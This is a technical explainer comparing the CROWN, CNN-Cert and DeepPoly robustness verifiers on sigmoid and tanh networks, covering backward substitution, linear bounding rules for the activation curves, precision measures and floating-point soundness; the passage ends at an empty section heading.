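# DeepPoly, CNN-Cert and CROWN on sigmoid and tanh networks: shared method, precision and cost

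## The proof task and the three tools

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on every input in a given region. Most research in the field concerns robustness in image classification, which means that no small change to an image alters the label the network assigns to it. Networks often lack this property. Researchers have found many "adversarial examples", altered images that look unchanged to a person but that a network misclassifies. CROWN, CNN-Cert and DeepPoly are programs from 2018 and 2019 that try to prove robustness automatically. They also work on networks with the smooth activation functions sigmoid and tanh, which most earlier verifiers could not handle.

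### Networks, perturbations and robustness

A feed-forward network computes its output layer by layer. The input x is a list of numbers, which for an image are the brightness values of the pixels. Each layer receives a vector z and computes σ(Wz + b), where W is a matrix of weights, b is a vector of constants, and σ is an activation function applied to each entry separately. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(y) = max(0, y). The last layer has no activation function and produces one score per class, f_1(x), f_2(x) and so on. The network's answer is the class with the highest score.

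A change to an image x₀ counts as small if the result stays within the perturbation ball, the set of all images whose distance from x₀ is at most a chosen size ε. Three distances are common. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel, the ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean distance, and the ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes. A value of ε means little without knowing which distance is used, because changing a hundred pixels by 0.1 each gives a perturbation of size 0.1 in ℓ∞, 1 in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ1.

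Let c be the class that the network assigns to x₀. The network is robust on the ball if f_c(x) − f_t(x) > 0 for every image x in the ball and every other class t. With ten classes, nine such margins must stay positive. Testing cannot prove this because there are too many images to check. An image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019), which introduced DeepPoly, points out that even two possible values per pixel give 2^784 images. A verifier instead computes a lower limit on each margin that holds over the whole ball and checks that the limit is positive.

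Whether the proof succeeds depends on how tight that limit is. In a toy network that Singh and colleagues work through by hand, the first score lies between 1 and 5.5 and the second between 0 and 2. From these ranges alone, the margin could be as low as −1, and the proof fails. When DeepPoly bounds the difference of the scores directly, it finds a margin of at least 1, and the proof succeeds. The first calculation does not account for the fact that both scores depend on the same two inputs and so cannot reach their worst values together.

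A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if it can prove every true property. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of 39 works, Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) observe that recent verifiers commonly give up completeness to keep soundness and speed. CROWN, CNN-Cert and DeepPoly all do this. A proof from any of them is a guarantee, but a failure to prove a property may mean either that the network has a real weakness or that the bounds were too loose.

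The loss can be large even on tiny networks. *CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2018) reports a test on a two-layer ReLU network with 20 neurons per layer, small enough for an exact solver to find the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that changes the network's answer. That perturbation averaged 0.0830, but the tool could certify only 0.0371, less than half of the network's actual robustness.

The soundness proofs behind these tools usually assume exact real numbers, but computers round. DeepPoly allows for this by rounding its lower limits down and its upper limits up. Meng and colleagues name only three works in their survey that take rounding into account. These include DeepPoly but not CROWN, which the survey also covers.

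### Why exact proofs are slow

For a ReLU network, an exact method exists in principle. Each ReLU neuron either outputs zero or passes its input through unchanged. Once the state of every neuron is fixed, the network is a linear function, which is easy to bound. But n neurons have 2^n possible combinations of states. Good solvers rule out most of them early, but nobody knows how to avoid exponential growth in the worst case. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no efficient general method is known and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

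Exact verification was practical only for small networks when the three tools appeared. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) report in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that Reluplex, the exact solver from Katz's group, could take a few hours on a single input to a network with 300 hidden neurons. In 2019, Singh and colleagues put the limit for complete verifiers at a few hundred hidden neurons, while the largest network in their own experiments had 88,500.

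Even approximating the smallest harmful perturbation is hard in general. Weng and colleagues showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of roughly ln n of the smallest harmful ℓ1 perturbation to a ReLU network with n neurons. When n is 10,000, ln n is about 9. Trained networks may be much easier than this worst case, but any fast, sound verifier for ReLU networks must be very loose on some of them.

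### Why sigmoid and tanh are harder

The two smooth activation functions have these formulas:

σ(y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−y))

tanh(y) = (e^y − e^(−y)) / (e^y + e^(−y))

Sigmoid rises from 0 to 1 and tanh from −1 to 1. Tanh is a scaled and shifted sigmoid, since tanh(y) = 2σ(2y) − 1. Their slopes are σ′ = σ(1 − σ), which peaks at 1/4, and tanh′ = 1 − tanh², which peaks at 1. Both slopes peak at y = 0 and fall towards zero on either side, so each curve is convex (bending upwards) below zero and concave (bending downwards) above it. Singh and colleagues' construction requires only that the slope is positive everywhere and that the second derivative is non-negative exactly when y ≤ 0. It therefore also works for any other S-shaped activation with these two properties.

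The case-by-case method is exact for ReLU because ReLU is linear on each side of zero. Sigmoid stays curved however finely its range is divided, so, as Meng and colleagues note, it cannot be encoded exactly as linear constraints. A verifier that uses linear arithmetic must first replace the curve with an approximation.

The difference also shows at a single neuron. Suppose a verifier has proved that a neuron's input lies between 1 and 3. A ReLU's output equals its input over that whole range, so straight lines describe it exactly. For a sigmoid, the straight line through the curve's end points has height 0.842 at the midpoint, while the curve has height 0.881. The gap is small, but every sigmoid neuron whose input can vary introduces some error of this kind, and the errors build up from layer to layer. A ReLU neuron introduces such an error only when its input range straddles zero.

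In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) proved that an algorithm can decide every verification question about networks that may mix ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU if and only if Tarski's exponential function problem has a positive answer. That problem, from the 1950s, asks whether some algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that involves addition, multiplication and the exponential function. It was still open in 2023, so nobody knew whether an algorithm could always give an exact answer for such networks. A positive answer to Tarski's problem would follow from Schanuel's conjecture in number theory.

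This obstacle matters less in practice because it disappears once one accepts a small error. *Verisig* (2018), a paper on control systems that contain neural networks, shows that determining which outputs a sigmoid network can reach is decidable for one hidden layer under mild assumptions, and for deeper networks if one relaxes every constraint by a small tolerance. Isac and colleagues add that the version with a tolerance is NP-complete. Even the approximate problem is therefore computationally hard, so the realistic choice for large sigmoid and tanh networks in 2018 was a fast, incomplete verifier.

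### The tools and their forerunners

The three tools follow the approach of two earlier ones, Fast-Lin and DeepZ. Fast-Lin, which Weng and colleagues published in 2018, encloses each undecided ReLU neuron between two parallel lines and combines the lines into a bound on the network's output. DeepZ, by Singh's group at ETH Zurich, tracks sets of possible values as zonotopes (a kind of symmetric polytope) and handles sigmoid and tanh as well as ReLU.

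*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, NeurIPS 2018) introduced CROWN, which extends the Fast-Lin approach beyond ReLU. CROWN accepts any activation function that can be enclosed between two lines. Unlike in Fast-Lin, the lines don't have to be parallel, so CROWN can adapt them to each neuron. It computes a certificate for a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

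CNN-Cert followed at the AAAI conference in 2019. It came from a group at MIT and IBM that included Tsui-Wei Weng and Luca Daniel, who also co-wrote the Fast-Lin and CROWN papers. It was designed for convolutional networks, the usual design for images, in which a small filter slides across the picture. CROWN and Fast-Lin were written for fully connected layers, so a user had to convert a convolutional network into a much larger, equivalent fully connected network before running them. CNN-Cert works on the convolutions directly and also covers pooling, batch normalisation and residual connections, which are standard parts of image classifiers.

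DeepPoly came from a different tradition, abstract interpretation, which analyses software by following sets of possible values through a program. Singh and colleagues presented it in January 2019 at POPL, a conference on programming languages. For every neuron, DeepPoly stores one linear lower bound, one linear upper bound and a numerical range. These components are close to CROWN's, although the vocabulary differs. Singh and colleagues wanted a tool that was more precise than DeepZ, scaled to large convolutional networks and stayed sound under rounding.

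### Two measures of precision

The papers on CROWN and CNN-Cert measure precision by the certified radius, the largest ε for which the tool can complete its proof. For the same network and image, a larger radius means a more precise verifier. The tools find the radius by bisection, because the lines around each neuron change with ε and no formula gives the radius directly. They compute the bounds for some ε, then try a larger ε if the margin is positive and a smaller one otherwise, until the gap between the ε values that succeed and fail is negligible. On MNIST networks with three layers of 1,024 neurons, Zhang and colleagues report an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.0212 for sigmoid and 0.0118 for tanh.

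Singh and colleagues use the verified count instead. They fix ε, take the first 100 test images, discard those the network misclassifies, and report the share of the rest that the tool proves robust.

The two measures are related, since an image normally counts as verified at ε when its certified radius is at least ε. They can still rank tools differently, because a few very large radii can raise the average, while the count depends only on whether each radius reaches ε. Suppose one tool certifies a radius of 0.010 on each of three images, and a second certifies 0.004, 0.004 and 0.040. The second tool has the higher average, 0.016 against 0.010. But at ε = 0.008, the first tool verifies all three images and the second only one. At ε = 0.02, the first verifies none and the second still verifies one.

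In experiments, the ranking of tools by number of images verified can change with ε. On a large convolutional MNIST network with ReLU activations, Singh and colleagues found that DeepZ verified 79% of the images at ε = 0.2 and DeepPoly 78%. At ε = 0.3, DeepZ verified 37% and DeepPoly 43%. A lead of one percentage point is about one image and would mean little by itself, but the same reversal appears on two smaller convolutional networks. On one of them, DeepZ was slightly ahead up to ε = 0.10, but DeepPoly led by 70% to 53% at ε = 0.12.

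The published figures also come from different tests. Zhang and colleagues averaged the radius over 100 images and tested each image against one randomly chosen rival class. Boopathy and colleagues did the same, but with ten images in most experiments. DeepPoly's counts require a positive margin against every rival class, which is harder. Comparing a radius from one paper with a count from another therefore cannot show which tool is more precise.

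Some papers call the bounds of CROWN, CNN-Cert and DeepPoly equivalent, while others report large differences on smooth activations. Boopathy and colleagues state in a single paragraph that CNN-Cert and CROWN return identical certificates when both use the same lines, and that CNN-Cert's own lines give certificates up to 260% better than CROWN's on activations other than ReLU. Both claims can be true, because whether the three tools are equivalent on sigmoid and tanh networks depends on whether one compares only the procedure that carries bounds through the layers or also the lines each tool draws around the curves.

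## The three tools run the same backward substitution

CROWN, CNN-Cert and DeepPoly all construct two linear functions of the input image that bound the network's output from above and below over the whole perturbation ball. A linear function is easy to maximise or minimise over a ball, so the two functions give proven limits on the output. The tools construct them by backward substitution, starting at the output and replacing each layer's values with linear bounds until only the input remains.

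For a network with m layers, let y_k be the vector of numbers that enter the activation functions of layer k, and let z_k = σ(y_k) be the vector that comes out. With z_0 = x,

y_k = W_k z_{k−1} + b_k

The class scores are the entries of y_m.

### Stepping back one layer

Suppose the verifier already has pre-activation bounds l and u for a neuron. It draws two lines that enclose the activation function over that range:

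s_L·y + t_L ≤ σ(y) ≤ s_U·y + t_U, whenever l ≤ y ≤ u

The slopes s and intercepts t depend on l and u, so they differ from neuron to neuron.

Each class score is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs plus a constant. For any layer k, such a sum has the form w·z_k + d, where w is a row of weights and d is a constant. To find an upper limit on the sum, the tools find an upper limit on each term w_i·σ(y_i). If w_i is positive, the term is at most w_i times the upper line. If w_i is negative, multiplying by it reverses the inequality, so the term is at most w_i times the lower line. For a lower limit, the tools use the opposite line in each case.

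For example, suppose that two sigmoid neurons receive the same input y, which lies between 1 and 3, and that a score equals twice the first neuron's output minus three times the second's. Over this range the chord, 0.111y + 0.620, is a valid lower line, and the tangent line at y = 2, 0.105y + 0.671, is a valid upper line. The upper limit on the score uses the upper line for the first neuron and the lower line for the second:

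2(0.105y + 0.671) − 3(0.111y + 0.620) = −0.123y − 0.518

This is largest at y = 1, where it is about −0.64. The true maximum is −0.73. A verifier that used only each neuron's output range, 0.731 to 0.953, would get −0.29, because it would combine the first neuron's highest value with the second neuron's lowest. The lines give a tighter bound because they express both neurons in terms of their shared input.

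Each neuron gets only one lower line and one upper line. Singh and colleagues explain that a second lower line would double the number of possible lower bounds on a sum for every neuron with a positive weight. A sum with ten such neurons would have 1,024 possible lower bounds.

After replacing the activation functions, the verifier can also eliminate y_k. Let s_i and t_i be the slope and intercept of the line chosen for neuron i, and let r be the row with entries r_i = w_i·s_i. Substituting y_k = W_k z_{k−1} + b_k, which is exact, gives a new weighted sum w′·z_{k−1} + d′ with

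w′ = r W_k

d′ = d + Σ w_i·t_i + r·b_k

The new sum has the same form as the old one but refers to the previous layer. The verifier repeats the step until it reaches the image, z_0. Each replacement can raise an upper limit but never push it below the true value, so the final linear function is valid for every image in the ball. Zhang and colleagues prove CROWN's soundness with this chain of inequalities.

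### The worst case over the ball

The remaining task is to find the largest value of w·x + d over all images x within distance ε of x₀. For an ℓp ball, Hölder's inequality gives the answer in closed form:

w·x₀ + d + ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The smallest value has a minus sign in front of ε. The norm ‖w‖_q is the dual norm, which measures how much a perturbation of size 1 can change the sum. For an ℓ∞ ball, q is 1, and the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, since the worst perturbation moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction. For an ℓ2 ball, q is 2. For an ℓ1 ball, the dual norm is the largest absolute weight, since the worst perturbation changes only one pixel, by ε. If the final weights are 3 and −4 and ε is 0.1, the sum can rise by up to 0.7 for the ℓ∞ ball, 0.5 for the ℓ2 ball and 0.4 for the ℓ1 ball.

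The verifier therefore needs no optimisation software. According to *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020), DeepPoly could instead solve two linear programs for every neuron, and backward substitution is a fast, greedy way to approximate their solutions.

### Where the pre-activation bounds come from

The lines require bounds l and u for every hidden neuron, which the tools compute by the same backward substitution. In the first layer, y_1 = W_1 x + b_1 is already linear in the image, so the closed form gives the exact range of each entry. These ranges determine the lines for layer 1. To bound a neuron in layer 2, the verifier treats it as the output, starts with its row of W_2, and substitutes back through layer 1. The resulting bounds determine the lines for layer 2, and the process repeats layer by layer up to the scores.

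Boopathy and colleagues describe this as treating the earlier layers as a small network of their own. *Certified but Private* (2026) describes it as calling CROWN recursively, and DeepPoly does it as part of processing each layer in order. In all three tools, loose lines in an early layer loosen the final bound directly. They also widen l and u in later layers, so the lines there must cover a longer stretch of curve.

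CROWN-IBP, a variant of CROWN described in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024), computes l and u for the hidden layers by plain interval arithmetic and substitutes backward only from the output. This saves time but usually makes the bounds less precise, even though the rule for drawing lines stays the same. Two tools therefore need the same method for computing l and u, as well as the same rule for drawing lines, to produce the same bounds.

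### One calculation in three notations

The three papers write this calculation so differently that the match is easy to miss.

Zhang and colleagues use matrices. Their Λ^(k) holds the rows r for the upper limits at layer k, with one row for each output, and Ω^(k) holds the corresponding rows for the lower limits. The recursion is

Λ^(k−1) = (Λ^(k) W^(k)) ⊙ λ^(k−1)

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The product Λ^(k) W^(k) is the step w′ = r W_k, and λ^(k−1) contains the slopes chosen by sign. The paper writes each line as α(y + β), so its intercept is αβ. Two further matrices, Δ and Θ, collect the β values for the upper and lower limits. After the last step, the upper limit on score j is

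γ_j^U = ε‖Λ_j^(0)‖_q + Λ_j^(0) x₀ + Σ Λ_j^(k) (b^(k) + Δ_j^(k))

where the sum runs over the layers and the subscript j picks out the entries for that score. This form has a small practical drawback for sigmoid and tanh. Where the curve is nearly flat, α is close to zero and β becomes huge, so Zhang and colleagues advise computing the product αβ directly.

DeepPoly has no matrices in its definition. Singh and colleagues turn the network into a list of assignments to variables, and each neuron becomes two variables, one for its input and one for its output. Every variable has a lower constraint a≤, an upper constraint a≥, and an interval from l to u. Both constraints are linear expressions in earlier variables. For a neuron's input the two constraints are identical, because the weighted sum is exact. For a neuron's output they are the two lines. To find a lower limit, DeepPoly takes the current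 expression v′ + Σ w′_j x_j and replaces it by

v′ + Σ ( max(0, w′_j)·a≤_j + min(w′_j, 0)·a≥_j )

The max and min have the same effect as CROWN's case distinction. A positive weight keeps only the first term, which uses the lower constraint, while a negative weight keeps only the second, which uses the upper one. Substitution continues until only a number remains. The last step replaces each pixel with x₀ − ε if its weight is positive and x₀ + ε if it is negative. The result is w·x₀ − ε‖w‖₁ plus the constant, which is the closed form for an ℓ∞ ball.

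Boopathy and colleagues write the same step with convolutions. Their Φ^r is the output of a convolutional layer before activation, whereas CROWN's Φ_k comes after activation, so the layer numbers do not line up directly. They split the filter weights into a positive part W⁺ and a negative part W⁻. The upper limit then has the coefficients

A_U = W⁺α_U + W⁻α_L

and the constant

B_U = W⁺ ∗ (α_U ⊙ β_U) + W⁻ ∗ (α_L ⊙ β_L) + b

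where ∗ means convolution. The lower limit swaps U and L. Convolving A_U with the previous layer's filter gives the coefficients for the next step back.

A convolution is a matrix multiplication in which most entries of the matrix are zero and the others repeat across positions. Unlike the original filter, A_U needs separate coefficients for each position, because the slopes vary with position. CNN-Cert still needs to store only the coefficients inside each position's window, which affects the running time but not the computed bounds. A residual connection adds a layer's input to a later output, so the only change to the procedure is to add the identity to the coefficients.

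| Quantity | CROWN | DeepPoly | CNN-Cert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines around a neuron | α_L(y + β_L) and α_U(y + β_U) | a≤ and a≥ of its output variable | α_L(y + β_L) and α_U(y + β_U) |
| Choice of line by sign | cases in λ and ω | max(0, w′) and min(w′, 0) | W⁺ and W⁻ |
| Coefficients, upper limit | Λ | weights in the upper expression | A_U |
| Coefficients, lower limit | Ω | weights in the lower expression | A_L |
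| Constant, upper limit | sum of Λ(b + Δ) | constant in the upper expression | B_U |
| Final limits on a score | γ^L and γ^U | l and u of the score's variable | η_L and η_U |

### Same lines, same bounds

Suppose two verifiers analyse the same network over the same input region, turn l and u into lines by the same rule, and carry every substitution back to the input. In exact arithmetic, they compute the same l and u for every neuron and the same limits on every score.

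The proof is an induction over layers. In layer 1, both verifiers minimise and maximise the same linear functions over the same region, so they compute the same bounds.

Now suppose the two verifiers agree on layers 1 to k − 1. The shared rule then gives them the same lines in those layers. To bound a neuron in layer k, both start with the same row of W_k. Since the weights in that row have the same signs for both, they choose the same line for every neuron in layer k − 1 (a weight of zero contributes nothing, whichever line is used). They therefore obtain the same row r, and from it the same w′ and d′. The argument repeats at each earlier layer until both reach the same linear function of the image, with the same extreme values over the region. They therefore agree on layer k and, by induction, on the scores. The same holds for a difference of two scores if both start from the same row.

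Boopathy and colleagues state this result for CNN-Cert and CROWN, and their measurements on an eight-layer convolutional MNIST network with ReLU activations support it. With the adaptive lines from the CROWN paper, both tools certify an average radius of 0.0237 in ℓ∞ and 0.0877 in ℓ2. In ℓ1, the average radius is 0.1541 for CNN-Cert and 0.1540 for CROWN. With Fast-Lin's parallel lines, the two tools again differ by at most 0.0001. Rounding or the stopping point of the bisection could easily explain gaps of that size.

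Other papers treat CROWN and DeepPoly as one method. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* calls DeepPoly "mathematically identical to CROWN" in a discussion of ReLU networks, and *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) uses "CROWN/DeepPoly" as the name of a single relaxation. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes both tools as the same greedy layer-by-layer procedure, which bounds the activation function with one line above and one below. This description applies to any activation function because it doesn't specify which lines to use.

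For sigmoid and tanh, only the condition about the lines fails. One different line in layer 1 can change l and u in layer 2. From that layer on, two tools can draw different lines even at neurons where their rules agree, because they apply the rules to different ranges.

### ReLU as a check

ReLU is a good test of the equivalence because the rules in the CROWN and DeepPoly papers can be compared directly. Both tools are exact when a neuron's range lies on one side of zero. When l < 0 < u, both use the chord as the upper line:

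u(y − l)/(u − l)

CROWN and DeepPoly both use either 0 or y as the lower line. CROWN uses y when u ≥ |l| and 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU curve. DeepPoly uses whichever line gives the smaller area between the upper and lower lines. That area is u(u − l)/2 for the line 0 and −l(u − l)/2 for the line y, so DeepPoly uses y when u > |l| and 0 otherwise. The two rules differ only when u = |l|, where CROWN uses y and DeepPoly uses 0.

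Exact ties should be rare in trained networks, whose weights are long decimals. They do occur in Singh and colleagues' toy network, mentioned earlier, because its weights are whole numbers. The network has two inputs, x_1 and x_2, each between −1 and 1, and computes

h_1 = ReLU(x_1 + x_2), h_2 = ReLU(x_1 − x_2)

h_3 = ReLU(h_1 + h_2), h_4 = ReLU(h_1 − h_2)

f_1 = h_3 + h_4 + 1, f_2 = h_4

The task is to prove that f_1 is always greater than f_2. Both neurons in the first layer have inputs between −2 and 2, which is a tie. DeepPoly takes 0 as the lower line and 0.5y + 1 as the upper line. Substituting backward, it finds that h_1 + h_2 is at least 0 and at most

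0.5(x_1 + x_2) + 1 + 0.5(x_1 − x_2) + 1 = x_1 + 2

which is at most 3. (Adding the separate upper limits of h_1 and h_2, which are 2 each, would give 4.) Since h_1 + h_2 cannot be negative, the ReLU in h_3 has no effect, and DeepPoly treats it exactly. The input to h_4 lies between −2 and 2, so h_4 has to be relaxed and ranges from 0 to 2.

Bounding the scores separately fails here because the lower bound on f_1 uses h_4 = 0, while the upper bound on f_2 uses h_4 = 2. DeepPoly instead creates a new variable for f_1 − f_2 and substitutes backward from there. The h_4 terms cancel, leaving h_3 + 1. Its minimum is 1, so the proof succeeds.

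CROWN's tie rule gives a different result on this network. With y as the lower line in the first layer, the lower limit on h_1 + h_2 becomes

(x_1 + x_2) + (x_1 − x_2) = 2x_1

which can be as low as −2. The ReLU in h_3 now has an input range from −2 to 3 and needs a relaxation of its own. Its lower line is again y, so the limit on f_1 − f_2 is 2x_1 + 1, or −1 in the worst case, and the proof fails. Fast-Lin's parallel lines, which have slope 0.5 in the first layer, give a limit of 0.25 and succeed. In the first layer, all three choices leave the same area between the lines, so area alone cannot tell them apart.

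At a tie, the lower line y can give a tighter bound than the lower line 0. Suppose y lies between −2 and 2 and we want an upper bound on the score ReLU(y + 2) − ReLU(y). The first term equals y + 2 exactly. Using y as the lower line for ReLU(y) gives an upper bound of 2, which is the true maximum, while using 0 gives 4.

These ties are the only exception to the match on ReLU, as long as the least-area rule is on. That rule is an option in ERAN, the software from ETH Zurich's SRI Lab that includes DeepPoly, and it is on by default. If a user turns it off, ERAN no longer follows CROWN's rule.

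### Differences outside the lines

Even with identical lines, the published tools differ in what they accept as input, how they compare classes and how they handle rounding.

CROWN and CNN-Cert accept an ℓp ball for any p ≥ 1. DeepPoly, as Singh and colleagues present it, works with boxes, which give each pixel its own lower and upper limit. An ℓ∞ ball is a box, so all three tools can analyse it. To handle an ℓ2 ball, DeepPoly would have to enclose it in a box, which is sound but imprecise. If all 784 pixels of an MNIST image had equal final weights, the possible change in the score would be 28 times as large over the box as over the ball.

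This restriction lies only in the last step. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) combines DeepPoly's backward substitution with the dual-norm formula and so covers every ℓp ball. Boxes have the advantage that the limits can differ from pixel to pixel. To verify rotations, Singh and colleagues split the range of angles into small parts, compute how dark or bright each pixel can become within each part, and run DeepPoly on the resulting boxes. CROWN's formula has a single ε for all pixels, but its backward substitution would work on such boxes too, since a linear function is just as easy to minimise over a box.

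The tools also compute the margin between classes differently. DeepPoly always bounds the difference of two scores directly, as in the example above. The main formulas for CROWN and CNN-Cert subtract an upper bound on the rival class's score from a lower bound on the predicted class's score. This calculation is weaker and can make two tools with identical lines look unequal. In a footnote, Zhang and colleagues describe a remedy, which is to replace the last layer's weights with the difference between the two classes' rows, so that the network outputs the margin itself. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) calls this common trick an "objective layer". The paper's algorithm needs only linear bounds in terms of the input, so it works with DeepPoly, CROWN or DeepZ.

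The tools also differ on max-pooling layers, which output the largest of several values. CROWN does not handle them. CNN-Cert bounds the maximum from above by a weighted sum of all the values plus a constant, while DeepPoly normally uses only a constant, the largest of the values' upper limits. For two values between 0 and 1, CNN-Cert's upper bound is half their sum plus 0.5, which is tighter than DeepPoly's bound of 1 when both values are near 0 and looser when both are near 1. The equivalence therefore applies to networks with max-pooling only if the tools also use the same pooling bounds.

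CROWN can also enclose an activation function between parabolas instead of lines. Zhang and colleagues used this variant only in experiments on ReLU networks, so it does not affect their sigmoid and tanh results.

The last difference is that DeepPoly accounts for floating-point rounding errors, while CROWN and CNN-Cert do not. In CROWN or CNN-Cert, rounding could make a very slightly negative margin positive, and the tool would then report a false property as proved. Singh and colleagues make the same criticism of Fast-Lin and consider the problem non-trivial to fix.

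To account for rounding error, DeepPoly stores each coefficient as a narrow interval certain to contain the exact value. This adds a case to the sign rule. If the interval contains both positive and negative numbers, either line could be unsafe, so DeepPoly uses the neuron's numerical range instead.

Sigmoid and tanh need a further precaution because rounding can tilt the computed upper line so that it cuts through the curve before the end of the range. Singh and colleagues found that this happens frequently when perturbations are small. DeepPoly detects these cases and replaces the two lines with horizontal ones at the curve's lowest and highest values. Horizontal lines are safe, but they discard the neuron's dependence on its input, which makes backward substitution precise. On some neurons, the implementation's bounds are therefore looser than DeepPoly's formulas suggest.

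ETH Zurich's SRI Lab states that ERAN is sound under floating-point arithmetic, except for the external solver that two of its other analyses use. This guarantee covers the verifier's own rounding, but the deployed network also rounds. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic they run on and change their behaviour to match. These networks fooled every verifier tested.

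## The tools draw different lines around the sigmoid and tanh curves

For sigmoid and tanh, CROWN and DeepPoly compute different lines from the same pre-activation bounds, l and u. In both tools, the lines depend on where the range from l to u lies relative to zero, where the curve changes from convex to concave.

### CROWN's rule

If l and u are both positive, the curve is concave over the whole range. CROWN uses the chord as the lower line and a tangent line as the upper line:

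lower: σ(l) + λ(y − l), where λ = (σ(u) − σ(l)) / (u − l)

upper: σ(d) + σ′(d)(y − d), for any d between l and u

Both lines are valid because a concave curve lies above each of its chords and below each of its tangents. If l and u are both negative, the curve is convex, so the chord lies above it and the tangent below.

Zhang and colleagues leave the tangent point d open, so two programs can both follow the CROWN paper and still compute different bounds. *Certified but Private*, which builds on CROWN, puts d at the midpoint of the range, which minimizes the enclosed area. The area between two lines over a range equals the width of the range times the vertical gap at its midpoint, so the best upper line is the lowest one there. No valid upper line can pass below the curve, and the tangent at the midpoint touches it. *Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear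 Approximation* (Xiao, Bai and colleagues, 2022) states the same midpoint criterion for activation functions and max-pooling.

When l is negative and u is positive, the chord can cross the curve, and so can a tangent at an arbitrary point. CROWN therefore makes the upper line pass through the left end point and looks for the smallest slope that keeps it above the curve. Let

q(t) = (σ(t) − σ(l)) / (t − l)

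be the slope of the straight line from the left end point to the point of the curve at t. A line through the left end point stays above the curve exactly when its slope is at least as large as every q(t) in the range. As t moves right, q(t) rises until the connecting line is also a tangent, at some point d > 0, and falls afterwards. If d lies inside the range, the upper line is the tangent at d, which satisfies

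σ′(d) = (σ(d) − σ(l)) / (d − l)

If d lies beyond u, q(t) is still rising at the end of the range, and CROWN uses the chord. The lower line is the mirror image. It passes through the right end point and touches the curve at some d < 0. If this d lies to the left of l, CROWN again uses the chord.

The equation for d has no simple closed-form solution, so CROWN finds d by binary search. *Certified but Private* proves that the solution is unique because, as the tangent point moves right from zero, the tangent's height at y = l strictly increases and matches the height of the left end point exactly once. For tanh with l = −1, the left end point has height −0.762. The tangents at 1, 0.5 and 0.25 have heights of −0.078, −0.718 and −0.930 at y = −1, so d lies between 0.25 and 0.5. Repeatedly halving this interval gives d ≈ 0.458.

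The search should stop slightly to the right of the exact solution. The tangent at 0.46 is a valid upper bound for the whole range because it passes just above the left end point, but the tangent at 0.45 passes just below that point.

### DeepPoly's rule

DeepPoly needs only the slopes at the two ends of the range and the slope λ of the chord. Let

λ′ = min(σ′(l), σ′(u))

Singh and colleagues then choose the lines as follows:

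lower: the chord if l > 0, otherwise σ(l) + λ′(y − l)

upper: the chord if u ≤ 0, otherwise σ(u) + λ′(y − u)

If l = u, both lines are the constant σ(l).

The smaller-end-slope lines are valid because the slope of an S-shaped activation increases until the input reaches zero and decreases afterwards. The smallest slope on any range is therefore λ′, the smaller of the slopes at the two ends. A line through the left end point with slope λ′ never climbs faster than the curve, so it stays below the curve. A line through the right end point with the same slope drops no faster than the curve as the input moves left, so it stays above.

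If l and u are both positive, the curve's slope is smaller at u, so DeepPoly's upper line is the tangent at u. If both are negative, its lower line is the tangent at l. CROWN's rule allows both of these tangents.

| Range | Line | CROWN | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| l and u positive | upper | tangent at any d in the range | tangent at u |
| l and u positive | lower | chord | chord |
| l and u negative | upper | chord | chord |
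| l and u negative | lower | tangent at any d in the range | tangent at l |
| l < 0 < u | upper | tangent through the left end point, or the chord if it touches beyond u | slope λ′ through the right end point |
| l < 0 < u | lower | tangent through the right end point, or the chord if it touches before l | slope λ′ through the left end point |

The choice of tangent matters even when the range lies on one side of zero. In the earlier example of a sigmoid neuron with a range from 1 to 3, the chord is the lower line. The area between the lower and upper lines is 0.078 with the midpoint tangent and 0.131 with DeepPoly's tangent at 3, which is 0.045y + 0.817. But DeepPoly's upper line rises only to 0.953, the sigmoid's highest value on the range, while the midpoint tangent rises to 0.986.

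### DeepPoly's lines are one choice within CROWN's framework

Zhang and colleagues present CROWN's rule for sigmoid and tanh as an example within a more general framework. Their soundness theorem holds for any two lines α_L(y + β_L) and α_U(y + β_U) that enclose the activation function between l and u. They require non-negative slopes only to simplify the presentation.

DeepPoly's lines meet these conditions. When the signs of l and u differ, the parameters are

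α_L = α_U = λ′, β_L = σ(l)/λ′ − l, β_U = σ(u)/λ′ − u

The slope λ′ is positive because sigmoid and tanh increase everywhere, and Singh and colleagues prove that the lines enclose the curve. CROWN's formulas therefore give sound bounds with DeepPoly's lines. By the induction argument for identical lines, these bounds equal DeepPoly's, apart from rounding.

For ranges that contain zero, every tangent at a point between CROWN's d and u is a valid upper line, since it lies above the concave part of the curve and does not pass below the left end point. CROWN uses the tangent at d, which is the steepest of these. If u is at least as large as |l|, DeepPoly uses the tangent at u, which is the flattest. If |l| is larger, DeepPoly's upper line has the curve's slope at l, which is flatter still.

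To use CROWN's lines for sigmoid and tanh, DeepPoly would only have to store a wider numerical range where they leave the exact output range, σ(l) to σ(u). DeepPoly normally stores the exact range, and it requires that a variable's two linear constraints never allow a value outside the stored range. Its own lines always meet this requirement. Singh and colleagues make a similar adjustment for ReLU. When they use y as the lower line, they store l as the lower limit, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

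### CNN-Cert's rule is not documented

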